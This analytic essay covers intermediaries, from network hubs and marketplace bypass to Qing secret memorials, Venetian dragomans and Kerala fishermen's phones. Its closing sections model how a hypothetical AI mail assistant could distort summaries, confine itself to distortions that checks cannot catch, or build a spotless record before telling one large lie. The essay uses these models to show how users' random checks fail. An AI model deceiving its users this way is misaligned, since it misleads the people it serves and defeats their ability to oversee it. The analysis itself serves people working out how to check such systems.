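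Another route may do little to weaken a hub if people keep taking the shortest one. A manager doesn't need a mail assistant, but it can still shape what she knows if she reads only its summaries because they are quicker. The rule that produced hubs, which rewards short routes, describes her situation better than the rule that rewards indispensability.

A second route may also fail to bring prices down. Hatfield (2019), in *Collusion in Brokered Markets*, tries to explain why American estate agents' commissions stayed high for decades although new agents kept entering the business. Agents need each other to complete sales. In the model, they post their prices before deciding which other agents to work with, so they can refuse to deal with anyone who charges less. This can keep prices high however many agents there are. Ruth and Sam can't punish each other this way, because either can buy apples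 from Ada and sell them to Ben without the other's help.

### What keeps a broker in place

The models mostly treat brokers as individuals with ties, but real brokers often have institutions behind them. In *Stabilizing brokerage*, Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom (2011) call brokerage a fragile relationship and identify three mechanisms that can stabilise it: social isolation, broker capture and organisational grafting.

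A socially isolated broker belongs to neither side, which makes it harder for the broker to join one side against the other or use the position to build independent power. Jewish courtiers and officials in Europe and the Islamic world are a possible example. *Jewish Retainers as Power Brokers* describes how they depended on the rulers they served, while often acting as patrons and representatives of their own communities. Rulers had less to fear from these officials because they would struggle to raise support among the majority.

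The people who filled these roles could suffer terribly for it, and rulers also used the courtiers as scapegoats. *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* examines pogroms, or mob attacks on Jews, in and around the Russian Empire's Pale of Settlement between 1800 and 1927. The pogroms broke out when economic shocks coincided with political turmoil, mainly in places where Jews dominated moneylending and grain trading. This link to occupation suggests that the attackers weren't simply blaming Jews for every misfortune. A broker's isolation may therefore keep the arrangement stable in ordinary times but leave the broker with few defenders in a crisis.

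Broker capture means that one side takes control of the broker. *Brokerage in Cross-Border Migration* (Faist, 2014) discusses research on recruiters who find workers in China for jobs in Singapore, South Korea and Japan. The research describes these recruiters, who might seem to stand between the state and the workers, as an integral part of a centralised system of government. A captured broker has a powerful ally with a reason to keep it in business. The workers may have good reason to distrust the broker, but they can't easily go around it if the same ally controls whether they can leave the country.

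Organisational grafting makes brokerage part of an existing organisation. Faist explains that in France, state authorities let civil society organisations house some people whose asylum claims have failed, and social workers decide who is eligible. The social workers link the authorities to people whom the state has refused but is still obliged to help. If a social worker resigns, the organisation can appoint another, so the bridge doesn't depend on a single friendship. Golub and colleagues suggest that grafting may be the most stable of the three mechanisms and demand the most from institutions.

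### An AI system as the hub

In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, every tie costs the same. Ties to an AI hub are much easier to form than ties between the people around it, because serving another customer costs the operator little, while two strangers still have to find time for each other. Whether a star network, in which people connect only through the hub, survives depends on how hard it would be for those strangers to connect directly. Easy ties to the hub help a star form, but don't by themselves help people go around it.

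An AI hub can also serve everybody at once, while Ruth can visit only so many orchards. When Goyal and Vega-Redondo limit how many ties each person can have, they expect several local hubs to form a ring, each with its own followers. A search engine's summaries have no comparable limit, so one service could replace the whole ring.

Replacing such a hub completely would take a direct tie between every pair of people it connects. In a firm with 1,000 employees, that means 499,500 ties, compared with 1,000 to connect everyone to one assistant. But nobody needs all of those direct ties. Suppose keeping one up takes a manager an hour a month. If the assistant's operator took a third of the value of her dealings with each colleague, as the hub does in the model, she and the colleague would each gain a sixth of that value by dealing directly. The hour would be worthwhile for her only if their dealings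 were worth more than six hours of her work a month. She would probably keep up direct ties with a dozen close colleagues and leave the other 987 to the assistant.

The operator would then lose the most valuable relationships first and might keep the rest for a long time. If AI tools found the right colleague and arranged the meeting, cutting the time needed for a direct tie to half an hour, the threshold would fall to three hours. AI can therefore strengthen a hub by saving it time on its own ties, but weaken it by saving everyone else time on theirs.

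An operator could also take less than a third of the surplus. If its share is *s*, each party gains only *s*/2 by going around it, so they will keep using it as long as *s* is less than twice what a direct tie costs each of them. If a direct tie costs 0.1, an operator that took a third would lose the pair, but one that took 0.19 would keep them. A falling cost of direct ties could therefore shrink the operator's rent for years without ending its position. If the operator profits through distortion, this gives it a reason to keep the distortion small.

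That limit works only if the parties know what they are losing. People in Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model can calculate exactly what the hub takes from them. Ada can find out the price of apples, but a manager who never learns that a summary left out an objection has no reason to seek out the colleague who raised it. When losses are hidden like this, a hub could survive even if direct ties are easy to form.

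A second AI service might be a more serious threat than direct ties. Sam couldn't afford to become a second hub because he had to pay for 98 ties, but an AI company pays far less for each new user and may have income from other products. Some rivals would have more trouble getting access, though. A rival search summary can draw on much of the same public web, while a rival mail assistant needs permission to read the firm's mail. Shopping and negotiating agents may also depend on other companies' agents to complete a deal. If so, those companies could punish a cheaper rival by refusing to deal with it, as Hatfield's estate agents do.

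Whether an AI intermediary introduces people depends partly on how its operator earns money. An operator that charges a flat subscription may lose little when its assistant tells an engineer to call a colleague in another department, and the customer may value the service more. An operator that earns money from each question or sale loses revenue whenever people meet and stop using the assistant. In Siedlarek's model the parties could make up for that loss, but an engineer has no obvious way to pay a software company for an introduction to a colleague.

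All three stabilisers have AI counterparts. A model has no relatives or party on either side, though its operator may have a stake in the outcome. A shopping agent whose operator takes payments from sellers is close to a captured broker. The assistant in a firm's mail system is the clearest case of grafting. Golub and colleagues regard grafting as demanding because somebody has to build the institutions that support it, but the firm has already built most of what the assistant needs, including logins, security rules and support staff.

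## When do buyers and sellers go around a middleman?

In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, Ada and Ben start dealing directly as soon as a tie would cost each of them less than 1/6. In practice, people who cut out a dealer like Ruth rarely leave a record of it. Online marketplaces have the closest thing to such a record, because they log messages, hours and payments until people leave. For example, a freelance marketplace introduces a client to a designer and takes a commission whenever the client pays. Once the two have met, they can arrange payment elsewhere and share the savings.

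Economists usually call going around a middleman disintermediation, but much of it is only partial. A designer who works with one client outside a marketplace may still use the marketplace to find the next.

Estimates of how often buyers and sellers bypass a middleman vary widely. An early draft of Gu's *Technology and Disintermediation in Online Marketplaces* cites a survey of a large freelance marketplace in which about 90% of transactions involved bypassing the platform. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Renter and Property Owner Meet on Airbnb* estimates 5.4% for Airbnb bookings in Austin, Texas. Astashkina, Bray and colleagues (2022), in *A Disquieting Lack of Evidence for Disintermediation in a Home-Cleaning Platform*, argue that at most one in 83 relationships formed on a cleaning app ended with the two sides leaving the app to deal directly. Some of this spread must come from the difficulty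 of counting deals that people are trying to hide. But bypass also seems to depend on conditions that researchers have varied or watched change.

### Trust between the two sides

A marketplace has to persuade strangers to trust each other before they will do business. In *Trust and Disintermediation*, Gu and Zhu (2021) tested the effect of increasing that trust. A freelance marketplace displayed freelancers' past satisfaction scores for a randomly chosen group and not for a control group. The trial lasted less than a month in early 2015 and had more than 5,000 people in each group, according to their registry entry, *A Randomized Control Trial of User Trust on an Online Two-Sided Marketplace* (2018).

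The scores made clients more likely to hire high-quality freelancers. But once trust was high enough, the scores also led more clients and freelancers to bypass the platform, which offset the extra revenue from hiring. Enache and Rhodes (2025), in *Platform Disintermediation with Repeated Transactions*, report that the scores reduced high-quality freelancers' hours on the platform by 13%. This is indirect evidence of bypassing, because clients could have started giving these freelancers shorter jobs. Lack of demand is a less likely explanation, since clients were more likely to hire them.

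Trust can also build without scores, as people get to know each other. The American Marketing Association's *Platform Exploitation* (2021) describes a platform that connects nurses with patients. The best nurses had the most opportunity to leave, and used the app less as they built their own clientele. Satisfied patients also introduced friends and relatives directly to their nurse, so some potential customers never tried the platform and would not appear in a count of departing users.

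### A channel the marketplace can't watch

To go around a middleman, a buyer and seller who trust each other still need another way to communicate. In October 2017, the Chinese government removed Skype from app stores in mainland China without warning, having already blocked Gmail and WhatsApp there. Gu (2024) used the removal to study an American freelance marketplace whose users relied on Skype more than any other outside channel. She compared mainland freelancers with similar ones in Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, where Skype still worked. The draft's main sample has 862 matched pairs of freelancers and 7,538 jobs, all for clients in the United States.

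Gu detected bypass with the marketplace's own software, which scans chat messages for words that suggest a plan to leave. Each word has a weight, and each job gets the score of its most suspicious message. The published paper reports that the block reduced bypass by around 18%. The reduction was greater for urgent jobs, highly skilled jobs and jobs that needed a lot of communication. It was also greater among experienced users and people hiring for themselves rather than for a company. In the draft, the jobs needing the most communication included software development, administrative support and customer service, while writing, translation and accounting needed the least.

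The block could have lowered the chat scores without keeping anybody on the marketplace, if asking to talk on Skype raised a job's score. The payment records are more reassuring. In the draft, hours and total charges per job both rose by roughly a quarter to a third relative to the comparison group, as we would expect if people finished more of their work on the marketplace. Slower work without Skype could explain the extra hours, but charges also rose on fixed-price jobs, where working slowly earns nothing extra.

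Even so, most of the bypassing continued after the 18% fall. Some buyers and sellers presumably found another way to talk, and others may have used the marketplace's own chat to agree to deal directly, despite the risk.

For *Platform Leakage and Disintermediation Prevention* (2023), Chintagunta, Huang and colleagues hired people to pose as buyers on a service platform and ask sellers to deal with them privately. The requests varied in whether the platform could monitor the conversation and whether the commission to be saved was large or small. *Measuring Seller Response to Buyer-initiated Disintermediation* (2023) reports that 51.7% of sellers were willing to deal privately, averaged over the four combinations. More than 40% were willing even when the platform could monitor the conversation. An unmonitored channel raised the share by up to 21.3 percentage points. Larger savings made no significant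 difference on average, because they attracted some sellers and put others off.

The experiment measured what sellers say when somebody asks them to bypass the platform, so it does not show that half of all relationships will end in bypass. If only one real buyer in twenty asked, and half of the sellers agreed, bypass would affect about 2.5% of relationships. Bypass can therefore be rare even when many sellers are willing, and it could rise quickly if asking became normal.

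### What leaving costs

A marketplace does more than introduce people. It may guarantee payment, handle invoices and settle disputes, and those who leave must do without. The model in *Platform Disintermediation* (2026) weighs these losses against the commission. Off the marketplace, the seller bears the risk that the buyer won't pay, as well as the cost of switching. Sekar and Siddiq, in their *Electronic Companion to Platform Disintermediation*, prove that both people gain by leaving only if

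*γ* > *r* + *s*/*p*

Here *γ* is the commission rate, *r* is the chance that the buyer is a bad risk, *s* is the seller's switching cost and *p* is the price on the marketplace.

For example, a designer charges £500 for a logo, and the marketplace takes 15%, leaving her £425. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the client won't pay, and dealing privately would cost her £20 in time and trouble, or 4% of the price. The right-hand side is therefore 9%, which is less than the 15% fee, so leaving is worthwhile. Any private price between about £468 and £500 would leave both her and the client better off. In the model they settle halfway, at £484, and she gains about £15 on average.

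If she thought the chance of not being paid was 12%, the right-hand side would be 16%. No price would then suit both of them, so they would stay with the middleman. This could explain why trust increased bypass only past a certain point in Gu and Zhu's trial. The trial concerned clients' trust in freelancers, whereas the risk in the model comes from the client, but the same reasoning applies whichever side bears the risk.

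The price of the job matters too. On a £100 job, the same £20 of trouble is 20% of the price, which is more than the whole commission. We should therefore expect a marketplace to lose its large jobs first and keep the small ones.

The designer could also lose future clients by going around the marketplace. Sekar and Siddiq consider an extension in which the marketplace bans sellers it catches. If the future clients she would find there are worth £3,000 to her, a 1 in 200 chance of a permanent ban cancels her £15 gain. But if she expects twenty such jobs from the same client, she gains at least £300, and it would take a 1 in 10 chance to deter her. Repeat business therefore makes people more willing to leave, unless they depend on the marketplace for a steady supply of new contacts. Enache and Rhodes cite evidence from an in-home healthcare platform in China that bypass was worse when clients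 and carers dealt with each other more often.

### Platforms that keep their users

In Enache and Rhodes' model of repeat business, a student meets a tutor through a platform and wants two lessons. She books the second lesson through the platform only if its conveniences, such as scheduling and insurance, are worth at least as much to her as the margin the platform takes.

Suppose the tutor will teach for £30 a lesson, and each lesson is worth £50 to the student, plus £5 for the platform's conveniences. If she can't leave the platform, it can charge £55 for each of two lessons. If she can leave after the first, it can charge only £35 for the second, because she could hire the tutor privately for £30 and give up the £5 of convenience. But it can then charge £75 for the first lesson because she knows the second will be cheap, so it collects £110 in total either way.

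This fails if some students want only one lesson, because they won't pay £75 for it. But if all students want two lessons and value the conveniences differently, the platform can do better when students can bypass it. Those who care little about the conveniences pay for the introduction and leave, while the others pay more to stay. A broker that can charge enough for the introduction can therefore lose much of its repeat business without losing much rent.

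Astashkina and colleagues studied a Moscow cleaning app that kept its users despite markups of up to 40%. The app tracked cleaners' phones even when they weren't working, so the researchers could look for bypass by checking whether cleaners went back to a home after their last official job there (Kellogg Insight, *Everyone Wants to Ditch the Middleman*, 2024). Cleaners were within 500 metres of the home about 88% of the time during scheduled jobs, compared with less than 3% between jobs and about 2% after the last job. The data covered 5,391 cleaners and 95,633 homes, so a large number of secret visits would have been hard to miss.

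The researchers could have missed some cases, because cleaners who deleted the app as they left would presumably have vanished from the data, and the researchers checked for only about a month after a relationship ended. Enache and Rhodes also cite an estimate that a European cleaning platform would have hosted 24% more cleanings without bypass, which would mean that roughly a fifth of all cleanings took place off the platform. Still, the Moscow result is strong evidence that people can stay on a platform even when they have a large financial reason to leave and an easy way to do it. The researchers didn't test why, but they suggest that clients liked the convenience and felt safer letting a cleaner into their home when a platform was involved.

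### A fee is easier to see than a distortion

Xie's *Platform Leakage* used location data in a similar way on a cargo-delivery platform and did find bypass. When the platform gradually introduced a commission for drivers, the share of deals that Xie detected off the platform doubled, rising by nearly four percentage points. Together with the undercover buyers' results, this suggests that introducing a fee may matter more than its exact size, although the two studies looked at different platforms.

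In all these cases, people could find out how much the middleman cost them. A driver sees the commission deducted from his earnings. Even in Moscow, a cleaner and a client could have worked out the markup by comparing what one received with what the other paid. Whether people leave depends on how much they believe they would save, and when the middleman charges a fee, that belief is usually close to the truth.

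When an intermediary distorts information, the user may not see the loss. Suppose a mail assistant's omissions cause avoidable mistakes that waste two hours of a manager's time each month, and reading the important threads herself would take one hour. As long as she thinks the summaries are complete, she sees only the extra hour of reading. The loss could grow to ten hours without changing her mind, unless she traced a mistake back to a summary.

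Inside a firm, most of the other obstacles to going around a middleman are low. The manager probably knows and trusts her colleagues, and she can call them. If she discovered a serious omission, she could start going around the assistant that afternoon. We may therefore learn more from marketplaces about what people do after they discover a distortion than about how long they take to discover it. The marketplace evidence also gives some reason to doubt that discovery would be enough to make people go around the assistant, since people who put up with a 40% markup for convenience may also put up with an occasional bad summary.

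A commission leaves less for the buyer and seller to share, so either may suggest going around the middleman, but a distortion can hurt one and help the other. If a shopping agent favours the products at the top of the page, the seller who paid to be there has no reason to warn the shopper. A seller further down has a reason, but can't tell which shoppers the agent steered away.

A middleman may distort information to protect a fee. In Sekar and Siddiq's model, a marketplace can earn more by giving sellers somewhat vague information about how risky each buyer is, especially when switching is easy. Suppose the designer has two potential clients, one with a 5% chance of not paying and the other with a 19% chance. If the marketplace tells her which is which, she takes the safe one elsewhere. If it tells her only that the average is 12%, she stays with both and keeps paying the commission. In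 Enache and Rhodes's model, a platform deliberately keeps some low-quality sellers, because buyers who might meet one are more reluctant to give up the platform's refunds. The designer knows what the 15% commission costs her, but she can't tell from a vague risk rating whether the marketplace could have given her a more precise one.

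## How have people checked or replaced intermediaries who controlled their information?

The freelance designer could ask other people about a client before accepting a job and compare their answers with the marketplace's vague risk rating. She could still use the marketplace. Rulers, ambassadors, farmers and fishermen have also looked for second sources when an intermediary knew things they didn't. Some had a new source working within weeks, while others still depended on the old intermediaries two centuries later.

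### Secret letters to the emperor

Under the Qing dynasty, which ruled China until 1912, officials reported to the emperor in documents called routine memorials. These went by imperial post to a Transmission Office outside the palace. Translators worked on them, and a secretariat normally drafted the emperor's replies. Because many people could find out what an official had written, he had good reason to leave out anything that might anger a powerful colleague. The Qing emperors were also Manchus, a minority who had conquered a mostly Chinese population, and they worried a great deal about security.

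They gradually built a second route, known as the palace memorial. Elliott (2001), in *The Manchu-Language Archives of the Qing Dynasty*, explains that an official had to write each letter himself. A private courier took the letter in a locked box or a sealed envelope to an office at the entrance to the inner palace. The emperor wrote his reply on it in red ink and sent it back. Academia Sinica's *Palace Memorial* adds that officials used trusted family workers as couriers, and that the letters bypassed the Transmission Office.

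Until at least 1728, routine memorials from the provinces tended to reach the capital sooner than messages sent by the new route. The emperors put up with the delay because they wanted to hear things that officials wouldn't put in a document that others would read.

Nobody seems to have planned the system. In October 1679 the Kangxi Emperor (ruled 1662–1722) secretly asked the general Anjuhū whether his region had gold, silver or other metals worth mining. Anjuhū answered about a month later. The emperor had refused to write on one of Anjuhū's earlier letters because it had no official seal, but within a few months he was writing on them directly. He also sent some orders by word of mouth, but Elliott suggests that this became impractical as the network grew, partly because messengers could forget things.

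The emperor used the letters to monitor the capital as well as the provinces. While he toured the south in early 1689, Isangga, a senior minister, sent him eleven letters from Beijing. One reported that the lantern festival had passed without fires or thefts. It also told him that people thought he had surpassed Yao and Shun, two legendary kings, so private letters could evidently be as flattering as public documents.

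A second letter was most useful when it covered something another official had also reported. In 1693 the emperor asked two hereditary servants of the imperial household, Li Xu and Cao Yin, for confidential news from the provinces, and they added notes on the weather and prices to their greetings. In 1709 he told another correspondent to include the price of grain from then on. If a governor reported that rice was cheap and a servant in the same city wrote that its price had doubled, the emperor would know one of them was wrong, although he might need a third letter to find out which. Secrecy helped because a governor who didn't know the servant was writing couldn't match his story to the servant's. The emperor read the letters and answered them in his own hand, so he could compare the reports himself.

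Comparing reports worked less well when the emperor made clear what he wanted to hear. According to the magazine The World of Chinese, Kangxi asked selected officials to report in secret on the misdeeds of his heir. No longer worried that others would report them, they sent him many damning letters, and he then renounced the heir. The letters may have been accurate, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because he had asked for misdeeds and some of the writers may have preferred another prince.

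The circle of correspondents grew slowly. The earliest were nearly all Manchu officials writing in Manchu, and ordinary Chinese officials joined only about ten years after Li and Cao began. In December 1722 the new Yongzheng Emperor ordered officials to return, at the end of each year, all the letters he had annotated. Elliott dates the start of a real system to this order, roughly half a century after the first secret letters. The National Palace Museum considers the system firmly established only under the next emperor, Qianlong, who came to the throne in 1735.

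Palace memorials had almost entirely replaced routine memorials by the nineteenth century, but the government didn't abolish the older kind until 1901. The officials who handled routine memorials therefore kept their work long after their monopoly on the emperor's information had ended.

About 33,000 palace memorials survive from Yongzheng's thirteen-year reign, roughly seven a day, which is a lot for one man to read and answer by hand alongside his other work. The Grand Council, a group of senior ministers who worked inside the palace, eventually took over transmitting the memorials and copied all of them. During Qianlong's reign, the memorials became much less private. An emperor who used them to bypass one group of officials now had to trust another, although he could still hear from many people in the provinces.

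### Interpreters in Istanbul

European ambassadors in Istanbul, the Ottoman capital, relied on interpreters called dragomans, who often handled much of the negotiation too. The Venetian ambassador, or bailo, usually knew no Turkish, so he might never find out if his dragoman softened a threat or left out an awkward question. Many dragomans came from families who lived in the city and had their own friends and interests at the Ottoman court, so ambassadors had reason to doubt their loyalty. Another problem was that some local interpreters could speak Turkish but not read or write it.

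Venice tried to end its dependence on the dragomans by training its own interpreters, but it depended on dragomans to teach them. *Conversion Among The Dragomans and The Language Boys of the Venetian Republic* dates its language school, in the bailo's residence, to 1551. The first pupils were two twenty-year-old notaries. Later apprentices trained for seven years or more, often under fathers, uncles and older brothers who were dragomans themselves. The bailo supervised their progress, though he generally couldn't speak the language they were learning.

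More than a century later, Venice still needed its dragomans. In the summer of 1660 they tried to stop work. Rothman's *Domesticating dragomans* connects this episode with their deep roots in Istanbul's courtly society and with Venice's efforts to turn them into loyal subjects. The stoppage failed, but the dragomans would hardly have tried it if they had thought Venice could easily replace them.

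Hiring a young man from Venice didn't guarantee loyalty either. Between 1596 and 1709, some dragomans and language students changed their religion, and these conversions affected relations between Venice and the Ottomans. Someone who spent years in Istanbul learning the language could also acquire friends, relatives and beliefs there. A longer stay would make him better at the job but leave Venice less sure of his loyalty.

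France started a similar scheme in 1669. *L'École des Jeunes de Langue*, a history from the French national library, explains that Louis XIV's minister Colbert founded the school because France lacked reliable local dragomans. Jesuits taught the students in Paris until they were twenty, and then in Istanbul. This gave France more control over their early education than Venice had when it trained apprentices in the bailo's house. But the school admitted the sons of both dragomans and merchants, and it produced new dynasties of dragomans.

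France had spent nearly a century building its scheme as an alternative to one group of specialists, but the scheme depended heavily on another group, the Jesuits. After France expelled them in 1762, the teaching became so poor that by the end of the old monarchy there were plans to close the school.

Neither country got rid of dragomans, although both gained some influence over who became one. Venice still employed them in the 1790s, shortly before the republic fell. It postponed their retirement because too few people knew Turkish well, understood Ottoman law and had good relations with high officials. Their bridging ties, such as an uncle's friends at court, were harder to replace than their language skills, because a school could teach Turkish in seven years or so but couldn't provide those ties.

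The schools may still have been useful as a check. If a student could follow a conversation, an older dragoman would have had to be more careful about what he changed, even if he still did all the talking. One trustworthy listener might have been enough for a check, whereas replacing the dragomans would have taken a whole staff with contacts of their own.

### A price from somewhere else

A farmer who doesn't know what soybeans sell for elsewhere is in a weak position to refuse a trader's offer. In October 2000, a private company that bought soy in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh began setting up internet kiosks that gave farmers wholesale prices. It also opened warehouses where farmers could sell their soy instead. Goyal (2010), in *Information, Direct Access to Farmers, and Rural Market Performance in Central India*, used data on individual markets to estimate the effect. Soy prices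 rose significantly after the kiosks arrived, and farmers planted more soy.

Since these were market prices, farmers who kept selling there should have benefited too. A trader who offered too little now risked losing the sale to a warehouse. Ruth was in a similar position once Ada could look up the price of apples. But a farmer who knows that an offer is bad still needs another buyer. The company provided the prices and the warehouses together, so we can't tell how much of the rise in soy prices came from the information alone.

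The company was competing with the traders for the same beans, so it wasn't a neutral source of information either. It had good reason to help farmers see when a trader was underpaying them, but it would have had less reason if the traders had gone out of business.

Fishermen in Kerala, in southern India, got a second source of price information through mobile phones, from companies that didn't buy fish. *The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) describes the sardine trade before phones. Fishermen at sea couldn't find out prices on shore, and they could usually visit only one beach market a day, so nearly all of them sold at their local one. At about 7:45 on the morning of 14 January 1997, eleven boats at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their catch. At two other beaches within fifteen kilometres, 27 buyers were about to leave without enough fish.

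Phone service reached the coast in stages, so Jensen could measure its effect by comparing each region that got phones with places where phone access had not changed at the time. He surveyed 300 fishing units at fifteen beaches every Tuesday from September 1996 to May 2001. The beaches were in three regions, which got phones in January 1997, July 1998 and May 2000. In the first region, the gap between the highest and lowest price on a given morning averaged 7.60 rupees per kilogram before phones and 1.86 rupees in the period after. The gap in the other two regions fell only slightly until they got phones as well.

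Prices within a region drew together within a few weeks of phones arriving, and the share of fishermen using them levelled off at 60–75% after a few months. The share of boats that failed to sell their catch on an average day fell from 5–8% to zero. On a typical day, about a third of fishermen now sold away from their home beach. They would ring several buyers from the boat and agree a price before landing.

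Fishermen's profits rose by 8–9% on average, even though the average price of the fish they sold fell by about 5%. They earned more because they threw away less fish and took their catch to where people wanted it. Shoppers also gained, because retail prices fell by about 4%.

Kerala is weaker evidence about dishonest middlemen than it might seem, because fishermen, buyers and local organisations all told Jensen that buyers hadn't colluded to hold prices down, before or after phones arrived. The fishermen had lacked information, but nobody was deliberately hiding it from them. Phones might also have helped less in places where fishermen must sell to a buyer who lends them money, because they aren't free to accept a better price elsewhere.

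Other researchers have disputed Jensen's methods and conclusions. But any other explanation has to explain why prices converged in three regions at three different times, in each case just after phones arrived there.

Jensen's model helps to explain who would pay for a second source. A fisherman gains from knowing the price elsewhere only when fish are plentiful near his own beach and scarce near the other one. If the chance of this is *q*, he should pay for the information when

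*q*(*xp* − *t*) > *k*

where *x* is his catch, *p* is the difference in price, *t* is the cost of the trip and *k* is the cost of the information. Suppose *q* is 1/4, the price difference is 5 rupees per kilogram and the trip costs 300 rupees. The information is then worth 300 rupees a day to a boat with 300 kilograms of fish, but only about 19 rupees to a boat with 75 kilograms. Jensen put the running cost of a phone at about 500 rupees a month, or 21 rupees per fishing day, so the smaller boat wouldn't buy one. In practice, the owners of the largest boats generally did buy phones first.

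The small boats still benefited. Profits rose by 184 rupees a day for fishermen with phones and by 97 rupees for those without. When fish were plentiful, the boats with phones went elsewhere, leaving more buyers for everyone who stayed. A second source of information can help people who never use it, as long as they share a market with those who do. This might not apply to a mail assistant. If one manager checks her summaries and finds a serious omission, her colleagues benefit only if she tells them or the operator fixes the fault for everyone.

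### Why some second sources took so much longer

The phones had a quick effect partly because companies had already built the network to serve coastal cities, and its signal happened to reach about 25 kilometres out to sea. A fisherman only needed a handset, which paid for itself within two months. He already knew how to bargain, and he could find out the same morning whether a call had been worth making.

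Unlike a fisherman, the emperor could order officials to write to him and punish those who lied. But he had to find people he trusted, and he and they had no agreed procedure at first. He could check a report of cheap rice against another report within weeks. Checking an official's loyalty was much harder, and the damage might be done before he found out.

The embassies had the hardest task because they needed interpreters with a rare skill, local connections and loyalty to a distant government. The years in Istanbul that gave interpreters the skill and connections could also weaken their loyalty. An ambassador who knew no Turkish also had trouble telling whether his new interpreter was better than the old one. He might notice that a negotiation had gone badly, but many things besides the translation could explain that.

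These histories may make second sources look easier to build than they usually are. Historians and economists can study the emperor's letters and the fishermen's phones because somebody built these second sources. People who never suspected their intermediary had no reason to build an alternative, and they left much less evidence. The periods of weeks or decades also begin when the new source appeared, so they leave out the time people had already spent without it.

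An AI intermediary could resemble either the fish market or the embassy, depending on what its users can see for themselves. A manager who doubts an AI summary of emails can immediately read the originals without learning a new skill. A firm that uses AI to negotiate in a language none of its staff speak is closer to the Venetian ambassador's position. It could hire a human interpreter for an important meeting if any were still available. Otherwise it would have to train one, for which Venice allowed at least seven years.

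## Can a second source expose an intermediary that distorts?

Most checks on an intermediary are partial. A language student at the Venetian embassy might have followed some of what a dragoman said to an Ottoman minister, but probably not all of it. Similarly, a manager can open a few of the threads that her mail assistant summarises, but if she opened them all, she wouldn't need the assistant. How much she can learn from a few depends largely on whether the assistant distorts many summaries or only one.

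### Checking at random

Suppose the manager picks one summary in twenty at random and reads the thread behind it, and that this always reveals a distortion. She then has a 5% chance of catching any particular distortion. If she checks a share *q* of the summaries, and *k* of them contain distortions, she misses each one with probability 1 − *q* and all of them with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Her chance of catching at least one is therefore

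1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With *q* at 5%, she has a 5% chance of catching a single distortion and a 64% chance of catching at least one of twenty. Her chance of catching at least one reaches 95% only after 59 distortions. Random checks therefore work reasonably well against repeated distortion but poorly against a single lie.

Checks can also fail. If she reads a forty-email thread in a hurry, she may miss that the summary softened somebody's objection. If she notices only half of the distortions she checks, her chance of catching any one distortion falls to 2.5%, and her chance of catching at least one of twenty falls from 64% to 40%.

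She would also have a 40% chance if ten of the twenty distortions were obvious to anyone who checked and the other ten were undetectable. But an intermediary that knew which ones were undetectable could use only those, and her chance would then be zero. For example, the assistant could delay mentioning an objection until after she has signed the contract, and its summary would still match the thread.

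The formula also holds only if the intermediary can't predict which summaries she will check. If she opens only the threads that look surprising, she will miss any distortion that makes a thread look routine. Choosing threads at random, for example with a twenty-sided die, would work better.

She may learn less than she hopes from catching one distortion, because even a good assistant leaves things out. Suppose an ordinary assistant accidentally omits an important reply from 1% of threads, while one tuned to hide objections does so in 2%. If she decided to suspect her assistant after finding at least 15 omissions in 900 threads, she would wrongly suspect an ordinary one about 4% of the time and miss a tuned one about 21% of the time. Checking 900 threads would take her nearly two years at two per working day.

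### Saving a lie for when it counts

Random checks might also deter an intermediary from lying. Suppose Ruth, the fruit dealer, expects £50,000 in rent from her position over the coming years and would lose all of it if Ada caught her in a lie. If Ada checks 5% of what Ruth tells her, each lie costs Ruth £2,500 on average. Ruth would therefore gain by telling a lie worth £4,000 but not one worth £200. Ada's checks would find nothing wrong for years, and would then have only a 1 in 20 chance of catching the £4,000 lie.

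Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies how people decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. Only actions can show that someone is reliable, so people become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. But an enemy can do this as well as a friend, and can tell the truth until a lie is worth more than the trust it would destroy, then lie.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) uses a small game to show how little a good record can mean. The game closely follows an earlier one by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A board, such as that of a trade union club, chooses a chair for each of five terms. One candidate is dull but safe and is worth 0.5 to the board every term. The other is worth 1 if she follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if she follows a different one. The board thinks there is a one in three chance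 that she shares its views. If there were only one term, it would choose the safe candidate.

Now suppose she doesn't share the board's views. In office, she gets 2 per term from following the board's policy and 3 from following her own. Out of office, she gets 1 per term from sticking to her own policy. If she follows her own policy in the first term, the board never chooses her again and she gets 3 + 4 × 1, or 7, in total. She does better by following the board's policy for three terms, tossing a coin in the fourth, and following her own policy in the fifth. The board can work this out and will still choose her for the first four terms. If she has followed its policy throughout, it is indifferent between the two candidates for the fifth. In the solution that Salonen and Wiberg describe, it then chooses her half the time, so her total is 10 on average.

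After three terms of perfect conduct, the board still thinks there is only a one in three chance that she shares its views, because she would have behaved the same way in either case. It learns something only in the fourth term, when the chance rises to one in two if she follows its policy again. Keeping her is still reasonable, since the board gets 1 instead of 0.5 in each of the first three terms. An intermediary with bad motives can therefore be useful for a long time. But this game gives every term equal weight, and if a bad fifth term could bankrupt the club, three good terms would hardly make up for it.

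Ada's record of checks has the same weakness. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that Ruth is honest, a 10% chance that Ruth lies about one thing in twenty, and a 10% chance that Ruth is a patient liar, who tells the truth until she tells one big lie. Ada checks 200 of Ruth's reports on small matters and finds them all true. Someone who lied about one thing in twenty would almost never pass 200 checks, so Ada can rule that out. The chance that Ruth is honest rises to 89%, but the chance that she is a patient liar also rises, from 10% to 11%, because a patient liar would pass every check.

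Intelligence services have given away real secrets to build records like Ruth's. The CIA's *Observations on Double Agent* describes how Soviet services passed true information through an important double agent, valuable enough to convince the other side that the agent was genuine. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treats double agents and cracked codes as resources that a government risks losing whenever it uses them, so it has to decide when the stakes are high enough. Axelrod warns that leaders may become overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes get large. He also suggests that better technology for observing opponents may increase the potential for deception. One possible reason is that a long record of ordinary behaviour makes people surer of a pattern, which the opponent can then break.

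Some results on reputation are more reassuring. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, find a limit on the number of periods in which a patient player is likely to break their word. This would reassure a shopper who makes hundreds of similar purchases more than a firm about to buy another firm.

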